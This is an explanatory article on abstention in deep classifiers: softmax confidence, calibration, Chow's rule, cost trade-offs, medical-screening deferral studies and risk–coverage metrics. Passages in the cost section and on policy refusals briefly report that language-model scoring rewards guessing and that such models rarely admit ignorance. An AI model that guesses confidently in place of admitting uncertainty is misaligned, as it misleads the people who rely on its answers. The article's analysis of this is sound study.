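# Uncertainty and abstention in deep learning: how a brittle network can know when it does not know

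## How a deep classifier answers and how it can decline to

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam for an email, or pneumonia or no pneumonia for a chest scan. A deep classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable values, called weights, which engineers fit to examples that people have labelled. These networks can be very accurate, but they return a class for every input, even one that falls where two classes overlap or looks like nothing in the training data. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) counts this as a drawback.

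Alternatively, the system can abstain, giving no answer on some inputs and leaving them to a person or another procedure. To do this sensibly, it needs a confidence score, a number computed for each input that tends to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The score that takes the least computation is one the network already produces in working out its answer.

### From class scores to softmax outputs

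The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class (a "logit"), and the class with the highest score is the answer. Raw scores can be negative or very large, so a final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. With scores $o_1, \dots, o_q$ for $q$ classes, the output for class $j$ is

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{q} e^{o_k}}.$$

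*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through an example with three classes. The network gives a picture scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives softmax outputs of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The network answers "chicken", the class with the largest output.

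Nothing in the formula justifies reading this as a 69% chance that the picture shows a chicken. The outputs always sum to one over the classes on the list, so a photograph of a lorry would also come out as some mixture of cat, chicken and dog. The softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from all three leaves the outputs unchanged. If all the scores were low because the picture resembled none of the animals, the softmax would discard that information.

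Training moves the outputs towards real probabilities, but only up to a point. It usually adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the output given to the true class. The loss is 0.37 if the picture above shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. Confident mistakes produce large losses, and averaged over all possible data, the loss is smallest when the outputs equal the true probabilities. For blurry photos that are shirts 60% of the time and T-shirts 40% of the time, the best outputs are 0.6 and 0.4.

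Engineers have only a finite training set, though, and a large network can often classify every example in it correctly. Once it does, multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one keeps lowering the loss. Doubling the scores in the example gives outputs of about 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02. The answer is still "chicken" and the classifier's accuracy is unchanged, but its confidence has risen from 69% to 90%. Engineers should therefore check a network's calibration (whether its outputs match how often it is right) on labelled data kept out of training.

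Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed how inaccurate a classifier's outputs can be as probabilities. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then fed it random noise. The average output for the predicted digit was 91%. On real digits that the network got wrong, the average was 86%. But they also found that outputs on errors and unfamiliar inputs tended to be lower than outputs on correct answers. An output that is useless as a probability may therefore still rank inputs roughly correctly, and abstention depends mostly on that ranking.

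### The same-distribution assumption and brittleness

To measure a classifier's accuracy, engineers set aside a random part of their labelled data, train on the rest and count the errors on the part they kept back. This count predicts errors in use only if the examples are independent of one another and the distribution is the same at test time as in training, an assumption stated in Wong's course notes, *distribution shift*. A distribution here means the process that produces inputs and their labels, including how often each kind occurs. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a random split makes the assumption true by construction for the data kept back. The assumption isn't guaranteed to hold in use, because the inputs a classifier meets there don't come from a random split of the labelled data.

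Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example where the pictures stay the same, but from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat, so no method that sees only the pictures could detect the change.

Real changes are milder, and people cope with many of them easily. A network that fails on them is brittle, and its brittleness takes three forms.

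- **Distribution shift** is a difference between the inputs met in use and those seen in training. A network trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs may do badly on cartoons of cats and dogs. When the input comes from a different source altogether, such as a picture of a horse, it is an out-of-distribution input, and no answer on the network's list is right.
- A **shortcut** is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. The pictures kept back for testing have grass in them too, so the test does not reveal the problem.
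- An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. The alteration can be a change to the pixels of a cat photograph too slight for a person to see, after which the network answers "dog".

Shortcuts, distribution shift and adversarial examples can overlap. A shortcut such as recognizing cows by the grass around them does no harm until the distribution shifts and cows start appearing on beaches. An adversarial example is also an input that the training distribution would rarely produce, but it differs in that someone has searched for it because the network gets it wrong. An error rate averaged over ordinary inputs is therefore very little help in predicting how the network will handle it.

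Brittleness hurts abstention as well as accuracy, because the softmax confidence comes from the same weights as the answer. If grass in an image raises the score for "cow", it also raises the confidence in that answer.

### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as when two patients with identical scans have different diseases. More data of the same kind would not remove it.

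Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model learned, as when a scan shows a condition that was rare or absent in training. More data could reduce this uncertainty.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suggest different reasons to abstain. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) pair aleatoric uncertainty with "ambiguity rejection", or withholding answers for inputs close to the boundary between classes, and epistemic uncertainty with "novelty rejection", or withholding answers for inputs far from the training data. This pairing is a little too neat, because Hendrickx and colleagues also count a model's errors as ambiguity when the model is too simple for its task, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary, and those errors are not caused by noise. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis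 and Trappenberg (2026) go further and call the usual split of a network's total uncertainty (an entropy) into these two parts a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the chosen model and features.

### The selective classifier

A classifier joined to a rule for withholding answers is a selective classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a pair $(f, g)$. Here $f$ is an ordinary classifier and $g$ is a selection function that takes the value 1 or 0 for each input $x$:

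$$(f,g)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1,\\ \text{no answer} & \text{if } g(x) = 0. \end{cases}$$

Two quantities describe how well the pair does. Coverage, $\phi$, is the share of inputs on which the system answers. Selective risk, $R$, is the error rate among those inputs. If $P$ is the distribution of inputs and labels, $E_P$ an average over it, and $\ell(f(x), y)$ equals 1 when the answer $f(x)$ differs from the true label $y$ and 0 otherwise, then

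$$\phi(f,g) = E_P[g(x)], \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{E_P[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi(f,g)}.$$

The numerator of $R$ counts only errors in the answers the system gives, because $g(x)$ is 0 wherever it abstains. Dividing by the coverage gives the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a hospital's network would classify 900 of 1,000 scans correctly if it had to answer every time. With a selection function, it answers 800 and gets 792 of those right.

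| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 792 | 8 | 800 |
| Withheld (what the network would have answered) | 108 | 92 | 200 |
| All scans | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 800/1,000, or 80%. The errors that get out are 8 in 1,000 scans, and 0.008 divided by 0.8 gives a selective risk of 1%, against an error rate of 10% with no abstention. (Strictly, these are estimates from a sample; the formulas refer to averages over the whole distribution.)

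The second row shows the drawback of abstaining. A radiologist now has to read 200 scans, including 108 that the network would have classified correctly. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed diagnosis would do and how busy the radiologist is.

Selective risk also depends on which 200 scans $g$ withholds. If it had picked them at random, the network would have been wrong on about 80 of the 800 scans it answered, and selective risk would have stayed at 10%. A perfect selection function would have withheld only the 100 errors, giving 90% coverage and zero selective risk. The usual selection function answers when the confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise, so its performance depends on how well the score ranks the inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the ranking is better than random, selective risk too. Plotting selective risk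 against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. A user can choose a maximum risk and read off the greatest coverage the curve allows, or choose a coverage and read off the risk.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe designs in which $g$ is a separate filter that checks each input before it reaches the classifier, so the score does not depend on the network's output. Such a filter works with any existing classifier and can reject inputs such as garbled data from a broken sensor, but it cannot detect when the classifier gives two classes similar scores. A selection function that uses the classifier's output can detect this, though it is only as good as the score it uses. The classifier and selection function can also be trained as one model with "no answer" as an extra output, which lets each adapt to the other but may require a new learning algorithm.

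### From magnetic ink to deep networks

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than deep learning. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957, reprinted in Agrawala, 1977) studied machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, which bad printing or noise in the device could leave ambiguous. Chow's design had one channel for each character and one for rejection, and a comparison circuit chose between them. A misreading was considered worse than a rejection, usually much worse, because undetected errors were the most serious worry.

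Chow then asked which design makes the fewest errors for a given rejection rate, which is the trade-off between coverage and selective risk. The answer, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls Chow's rule, is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. The proof assumes that the designer knows how often each character occurs and how noise distorts it, and so can calculate these probabilities. Chow conceded that realistic estimates of the noise are not easy to get. They are far harder to get for a deep network classifying photographs, so the softmax output has to substitute for the unknown probabilities.

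In the following decades, researchers extended the reject option to other kinds of classifiers. Hellman did so in 1970 for nearest-neighbour rules, which label an input by the most similar training examples, and Fumera and Roli in 2002 for support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin. In work published in 1995 and 2000, Cordella, De Stefano and their colleagues added the option to small neural networks by putting a threshold on the network's largest output. Their method required the user to specify how heavily to penalize errors and rejections.

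Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet considered selective classification for deep networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested the largest softmax output as an error detector the year before, but had not built a selective classifier from it. Theirs needs no assigned costs, which are hard to specify when, for example, an autopilot hands control back to the driver. The user instead chooses a tolerable selective risk, and an algorithm looks for a threshold on a trained network's score that will meet it. Geifman and El-Yaniv left open how to train $f$ and $g$ together, and Ruggieri and Pugnana report that several network designs since 2019 address abstention. The score is still the weak point, because an abstention rule can be no better than the uncertainty estimate it uses, and Gillis and Trappenberg found in 2026 that conventional deep networks lack reliable estimates.

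## The argument for letting a network abstain

The argument for letting a hospital's network abstain, despite the extra work for radiologists, has four premises:

1. Training cannot remove every error the network will make in use.
2. A wrong answer costs more than no answer.
3. The system can compute something, before anyone knows the truth, that separates likely errors from likely successes.
4. Someone or something can handle the withheld cases.

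If any of these is false, the hospital would do better to let the network answer everything, or to do without it.

### Errors that training leaves behind

Some errors come from ambiguity in the scans, which training can't remove, and others come from gaps in the training data. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, mention patients with situs inversus, whose organs mirror the usual arrangement. A network that locates organs on MRI scans may have had no such patient in its training set. Engineers can collect more data once they know about a gap, but until then the network will still give answers for cases its training data didn't cover.

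The argument for abstaining differs between ambiguous inputs and gaps in the training data. Most of the errors that no training can remove come from ambiguous inputs, and a second look at the same image won't fix them either. Handing an ambiguous scan to a radiologist therefore helps only if the radiologist can find out more, from another test or the patient's history. A radiologist can recognise mirrored organs from the image alone, so handing over that scan helps even without new information, though more training data might one day remove the network's error too.

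This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. The argument requires only that the network keep making errors after the hospital starts using it, and that a person with more knowledge or information could correct some of them, which is hard to deny.

### What an error and an abstention cost

Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$, an abstention costs $c$ and a right answer costs nothing. If the network's answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, and withholding it costs $c$. The system should answer only if

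$$(1-p)L \le c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p \ge 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

This is Chow's rule with the threshold calculated from the penalties for errors and abstentions. Ruggieri and Pugnana trace this version to Chow's 1970 paper. If the penalty for an error is 20 times the penalty for an abstention ($L = 20$, $c = 1$), the system should answer only when it has at least a 95% chance of being right.

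In the hospital example, each error costs 20 and each abstention costs 1. The network made 100 errors when it answered on all 1,000 scans, for a total cost of 2,000. With a selection function, it made 8 errors and abstained on 200 scans, for a total cost of 8 × 20 + 200 × 1 = 360. The table repeats the calculation for lower and higher error costs, and adds the option of having a radiologist read every scan.

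| Cost of an error (abstention = 1) | Threshold | Network answers all 1,000 | Network answers 800 | Radiologist reads all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 200 | 216 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 95% | 2,000 | 360 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If an error costs only twice as much as an abstention, abstaining costs more than it saves. The hospital spends 200 on handovers to avoid 92 errors that would have cost 184. Chow's rule would also withhold nothing at this ratio, because the likelier of two classes always has a probability of at least 50%. If an error costs 100 times as much as an abstention, the 8 remaining errors cost as much as having a radiologist read the other 800 scans, so the hospital might as well not use the network. Withholding these 200 scans therefore costs less than either withholding none or having a radiologist read them all only if an error costs between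 about 2.2 and 100 times as much as an abstention.

The same reasoning explains why people guess in exams. If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, then $c = L$, so the threshold is 0% and guessing never loses marks. The same incentive arises when developers score language models.

A single value of $L$ is a simplification, because missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Let $L_m$ be the loss from a miss, $L_f$ the loss from a false alarm, and $d$ the probability that the patient has the disease. The expected loss is $dL_m$ for answering "healthy" and $(1-d)L_f$ for answering "disease". The system should answer "healthy" when $d \le c/L_m$, "disease" when $d \ge 1 - c/L_f$, and abstain in between. With $L_m = 100$, $L_f = 5$ and $c = 1$, it would call a patient healthy only if the chance of disease was at most 1%, but would report disease at 80% or above.

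The value of $c$ should also include the radiologist's errors. The total of 360 assumes that the radiologist reads every withheld scan correctly. If the radiologist gets 10% of them wrong, $c$ becomes 1 for the reading plus an average of 2 for the errors. The threshold then drops to 85% and the total rises to 760. Abstaining still gives a lower total than answering everything until the radiologist errs on 41% of the withheld scans, compared with the 46% that the network would have got wrong.

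Hospitals rarely have agreed figures for $L$ and $c$, and Ruggieri and Pugnana note that the right penalty for an abstention depends heavily on context. Choosing a confidence threshold directly still implies a ratio of $L$ to $c$. A hospital that sets the threshold at 95% is acting as if an error were 20 times as bad as a handover, whether or not anyone there has considered that ratio.

### Separating likely errors from likely successes

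A deep network's score is only a substitute for the probability $p$ in Chow's rule, but there is good evidence from breast screening that such a score can rank inputs well enough to be useful.

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study, led by Sarah Verboom, of 41,469 screening exams. For each exam, the network gave a probability of cancer and an estimate of its own uncertainty. The best uncertainty measure the researchers found was the entropy of the average cancer score for the most suspicious region. This entropy is highest when the score is 50% and falls towards zero as the score nears 0% or 100%. The researchers chose thresholds on half the patients and tested them on the other half.

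The network was certain about 38% of the exams. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random exam with cancer above a random exam without, was 0.96 on these exams and 0.87 on the rest. If the network alone had decided the exams it was certain about and two radiologists had read the others, screening would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 under standard double reading, and recalled almost the same number of women for further tests. The network would have confidently dismissed one cancer that the radiologists had found.

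The score separated harder exams from easier ones, but both halves of the data came from one screening programme in Utrecht. The result supports the premise for familiar inputs but leaves open how the score would behave elsewhere. Younger women with dense breasts were also more likely to get an uncertain result.

### Handing cases to people

A system can take a person's abilities into account when deciding whether to defer to them. In an early large test of deferral in medical imaging, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built CoDoC, a small program that uses only the confidence score of a finished diagnostic network. They trained it on past cases that included the network's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis, from which they estimated how often the network and the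 clinicians were right at each score. CoDoC hands a case to a clinician when the network's score falls in a range where the clinicians do better.

Researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened at two English centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements, had found 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the healthy women. The network alone found 64.9% and cleared 93.9%. CoDoC, with double reading for the cases it handed over, found 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. Combining the network with clinicians can give better results than either alone when they make different mistakes.

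In the same study, CoDoC was tested on tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays in Bangladesh, where it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial networks. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the results. A hospital therefore can't assume that an accurate network's confidence score will be useful for deferral.

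CoDoC was tested on old records, but *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied a related design in actual use, among 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software labelled 56.7% of exams normal and 1.5% highly suspicious, and left the rest unlabelled. Radiologists still read every exam, but the software displayed an alert if one of them judged a highly suspicious exam to be normal. Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

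Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. Much of the gain may also have come from the software's confident answers, since radiologists found 204 cancers, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, after accepting an alert. Eisemann and colleagues provide better evidence for abstention by calculating what would happen if nobody read the exams the software labelled normal. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls would be 15% lower.

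Their timings show that withheld cases take longer than average to read. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on exams labelled normal and 67 seconds on the rest. In the AI group, exams labelled normal made up 59% of exams but only about 46% of the reading time. Some of the difference may arise because the radiologists could see the label, but a hospital that counts only exams would probably overestimate the time saved.

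*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. In one group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each exam and helped them spot suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every exam without AI. The trial counted cancers found between screening rounds, which screening had missed or which had developed since. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI group did statistically no worse. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with no increase in false alarms. This is stronger evidence that AI can safely direct radiologists' attention, but it doesn't test full automation, because at least one radiologist read every exam.

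Trials like this are rare. Of the 21 studies in the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, 18 were retrospective, only one was a randomised trial, and none measured patients' health outcomes.

Studies that use old records also assume that when the AI withholds a prediction, people treat the case as they would if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each treated nine simulated patients, based on real ones, admitted with breathing failure. The cause could be any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease, each of which has its own treatment. The clinicians treated the first three patients without the AI. For the other six, half the clinicians,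 chosen at random, saw all the AI's predictions, while the rest saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any predictions likely to mislead.

The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and deliberately withheld some correct ones too, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. The table gives the results for the conditions on which the AI was likely to mislead.

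| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI's prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the bad predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the abstention message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to other causes. The problem was concentrated among clinicians who had never used such a tool, so training might help. However, the experienced group also contained more physicians and differed in age and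 sex.

The clinicians knew the patients weren't real, and their overall accuracy with withheld predictions was not significantly lower than with no AI. Still, the rise in missed treatments is a harm from abstention that simulations on old records can't detect. It should be included in $c$, and it may be large here because leaving breathing failure untreated can do more harm than giving unnecessary treatment.

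### What abstention is and is not

A network can report low confidence and still answer. It abstains only when a rule withholds answers with low confidence scores. Kompa and colleagues would still display these answers but flag them for human review. Jabbour's results are a reason for caution, because clinicians did worst when they saw misleading predictions, though none of those predictions were flagged.

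Hall (2026) describes a system that tells radiologists how reliable the AI's reading of a mammogram is, in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*. The system had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer, so calling everyone healthy would be right more than 99% of the time. The test must therefore have included a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does.

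Refusing on policy grounds has nothing to do with uncertainty. A language model, a network that generates text, may decline to explain how to make a poison even if it could do so accurately, because its developers trained it to refuse. Better knowledge would reduce a model's need to abstain but not its refusals, so anyone measuring abstention has to count the two separately. According to DeBonis's University of Colorado article *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, language models don't readily admit ignorance by default, although some interventions help.

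Deferral sends the case to a particular recipient. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe methods that learn to defer by comparing the network's likely errors with the recipient's, as CoDoC does. Such a system may answer a doubtful case because the person would probably do worse. It may also hand over a case it would probably get right because the person is almost never wrong on cases of that kind. A plain abstention rule doesn't account for these differences and uses the same $c$ for every case.

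A set-valued answer gives several classes instead of one, such as "pneumonia or heart failure". Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled data to build sets that contain the true class with a chosen probability. If the only classes are "healthy" and "diseased", a set containing both is no more useful to a doctor than an abstention, but with fifty possible diseases, a set of two rules out the other 48.

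Abstention is related to what philosophers call suspension of judgement. Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement is an attitude towards a question, and more than the absence of a belief. Someone who has never wondered whether Finland has an even number of lakes has no belief about it, but hasn't suspended judgement either. Friedman also ties suspension to inquiry and to keeping the question open. A selective classifier only compares a score with a threshold and leaves any inquiry to the radiologist. Daniela Schuster compares abstaining machine-learning systems with suspended judgement and finds some designs closer to it than others. The cost argument doesn't depend on whether a system suspends judgement in this sense, since it requires only that the system give no answer when an error is too likely.

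### Objections

An alternative to abstention is to make the network robust. A network that recognised cows by their shape would get the cow on the beach right, and nobody would need to check the picture. With abstention, someone has to check a picture every time the network's weakness shows up, and engineers may feel less pressure to fix it.

Robustness is the better remedy where engineers can achieve it. But to match the cost of 360 through accuracy alone, the hospital's network would have to cut its errors from 100 to 18 per 1,000 scans, or to 38 if the radiologist misreads 10% of the withheld scans. Robustness also can't show which disease a patient has when a scan fits two equally well, or let a network label a picture of a horse correctly when the only choices are "cat" and "dog". The two approaches also help each other. A more accurate network with a good score needs to withhold fewer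 cases, and once a radiologist has labelled the withheld cases, they are useful training data from the areas where the network is weak.

A more serious worry is that the uncertainty score may be as brittle as the answer when the same weights produce both. An attacker can target either, but the score can also fail without an attack. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical models that handle images and text, cites findings that models rarely abstain where it matters clinically, and evidence that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when calibration looks good on average.

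The direct damage from a bad signal is limited. In the worst case, the hospital's network would withhold 200 scans it had right and answer all 100 it had wrong, for a total penalty of 2,200, only 200 more than if it never abstained. The indirect damage could be much greater, because a radiologist who believes the network withholds its doubtful cases may stop checking the answers it does give. The hospital should therefore measure the error rate among answered scans before anyone relies on the network, using scans like those it will be used on and checking rare conditions separately. This test can't cover changes nobody foresaw, so the objection still holds for unfamiliar inputs unless the system has some protection that doesn't depend on the network's confidence.

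The last objection is that a system that abstains too much is useless. A system can avoid all errors by never answering, so a low selective risk means little unless we also know the coverage. Even a moderately cautious system may hand so many cases back to its users that they gain almost nothing from it.

Coverage varies widely in practice. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews systems that clear some X-rays without a radiologist. These systems handled 42.3% of X-rays on average, but the figure ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, depending largely on whether the patients came from the general population or a higher-risk group. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a system for grading liver scarring reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7–92.0%.

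A better uncertainty estimate can raise coverage without adding errors. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two methods for detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The method that used uncertainty estimates deferred 36% of patients, while the method without them deferred 69%. Both had the same F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

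Beyond some point, though, raising coverage leads to more errors. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two ways of letting AI replace the second radiologist on some mammograms. One saved 37% of the reading workload and missed no cancer that double reading had found, while the other saved 44% and missed one such cancer.

Even high coverage may save less time than it seems to. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, reading a screening mammogram takes only 30–60 seconds and is one part of a breast radiologist's job. Replacing one of the two readers on every exam would halve the reading, with only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload. So a selective classifier can pass Chow's test on every scan it answers and still save too little time to justify buying it.

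## What a confidence score must get right

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is well calibrated if its values match how often the network is right, and it orders answers well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Abstention depends mainly on the ordering, because a threshold only separates high scores from low ones.

### Two toy networks

Suppose two networks each classify 900 of 1,000 scans correctly. One gives every answer a confidence of 90%. This score is perfectly calibrated, but a hospital can't use it to choose which answers to withhold. The other network gives 99% to each of its right answers and 98% to each of its wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, since the answers with 98% confidence are never right, but withholding every answer below 98.5% would remove all 100 errors and no correct answers.

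If an error costs 20 times as much as an abstention, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 95%. With the constant score, every scan falls below the threshold, so a radiologist reads all 1,000 at a cost of 1,000. The hospital can't do better with such an uninformative score, because answering a scan has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 1 for abstaining. With the overconfident score, every scan clears the threshold, so the system answers all of them and its 100 errors cost 2,000. If the hospital instead chose the threshold using labelled scans, it would set it at 98.5% and reduce the cost to 100.

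Labelled scans can therefore make up for bad calibration but not for bad ordering. Calibration still matters when someone treats the score as a probability. A doctor may read it that way on the screen, and a hospital that gives different weights to missed diseases and false alarms needs real probabilities to compare with its thresholds.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the answers on a labelled test set into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the accuracy, and then they average these differences, giving more weight to fuller bins. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers,

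$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

The constant score has an ECE of zero. For the overconfident score, the ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.107 if 98% and 99% fall in different bins. If they fall in the same bin, that bin has an average confidence of 98.9% and an accuracy of 90%, so the ECE drops to 0.089 even though the network has not changed.

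Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), is the most common correction. Engineers divide all the raw class scores by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. They choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out labelled data. In the earlier example with cat, chicken and dog, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "chicken" from 69% to 52% without changing the answer.

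A correction can also work on the finished confidence score, for example by turning every 99% into 90% and every 98% into 85%. If it always gives higher values to higher scores, it keeps the inputs in the same order. At any given coverage, the system then answers the same inputs and makes the same errors, and only the threshold value changes. Histogram binning does worse because it replaces all the scores in a bin with one value, so the system can no longer rank those inputs by confidence.

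Temperature scaling is slightly different because it acts on all the class scores before they become one confidence score. With two classes, confidence depends only on the top score's lead over the other, so changing the temperature can't change how inputs rank by confidence. With three or more classes, the ranking can change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example with two inputs. On the first, the top class leads both rivals by 1. On the second, it leads one rival by 0.1 and the other by 3. The first input has the higher confidence at $T = 1$, 57.6% against 51.2%, but the lower at $T = 3$, 41.1% against 42.8%. Raising the temperature shifts probability to the distant rival on the second input, but the top class shares that loss with its close rival, so its confidence falls less than on the first input.

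Such swaps happen only when the rivals' scores are finely matched, so Rabanser and Papernot expect temperature scaling to change the order only a little. They also warn against vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, because it made the ordering worse in earlier experiments.

### How good an ordering could be

The risk–coverage curve shows the effect of the ordering at every threshold, but the curve also improves when the network makes fewer errors. To judge the ordering, we need to know how good the curve could be for a network with the same accuracy. Let $a$ be the accuracy with no abstention and $\phi$ the coverage. A perfect ordering puts every right answer above every wrong one, so the system gives only right answers until it has used them all up. After that, every further answer is wrong:

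$$\text{best accuracy at coverage } \phi = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi \le a,\\ a/\phi & \text{if } \phi > a. \end{cases}$$

This is the perfect-ordering bound. The hospital's network has $a = 0.9$, so the bound at 80% coverage is 100%. The network's actual accuracy there is 99%, one point below the bound. At 95% coverage, no ordering could give an accuracy above 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%.

Real scores often can't reach the bound, however good the network is. If two patients have identical scans but different diseases, any score computed from the scan is the same for both. The network will be right about one and wrong about the other, and no score can rank the right answer above the wrong one.

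### Summing up the curve in one number

Researchers who compare many methods usually want one number per method. The most common is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), the average selective risk over all coverages. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the calculation for a test set of $N$ inputs. Rank the answers from most to least confident, work out the error rate $R_i$ among the top $i$, and average:

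$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i.$$

An error near the top of the ranking counts much more than one near the bottom, because it raises the error rate when few other answers are included. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an error's weight as minus the logarithm of the coverage at which the system first accepts it. The weight is 4.6 for an error first accepted at 1% coverage, 0.7 at 50% and 0.1 at 90%.

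Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting is excessive and propose the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). They divide the errors among the answered inputs by the number of all inputs, including those withheld, and then average over coverages as before. Moving an error down one place now improves the result by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. For large test sets,

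$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-q)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where $q$ is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. This $q$ is the AUROC for errors, equal to 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for a random one. The formula guarantees that better accuracy or better ordering, with the other unchanged, always lowers the AUGRC.

The AURC does not guarantee this. The table compares three systems that each classify 20 inputs. Lower is better in the last two columns.

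| System | Confidence ranks of its errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st, 20th | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.053 |
| B | 10th, 11th | 90% | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| C | 8th, 9th, 10th | 85% | 0.41 | 0.133 | 0.090 |

System C makes more errors than A and ranks its answers worse, but has the better AURC because A's most confident answer is wrong.

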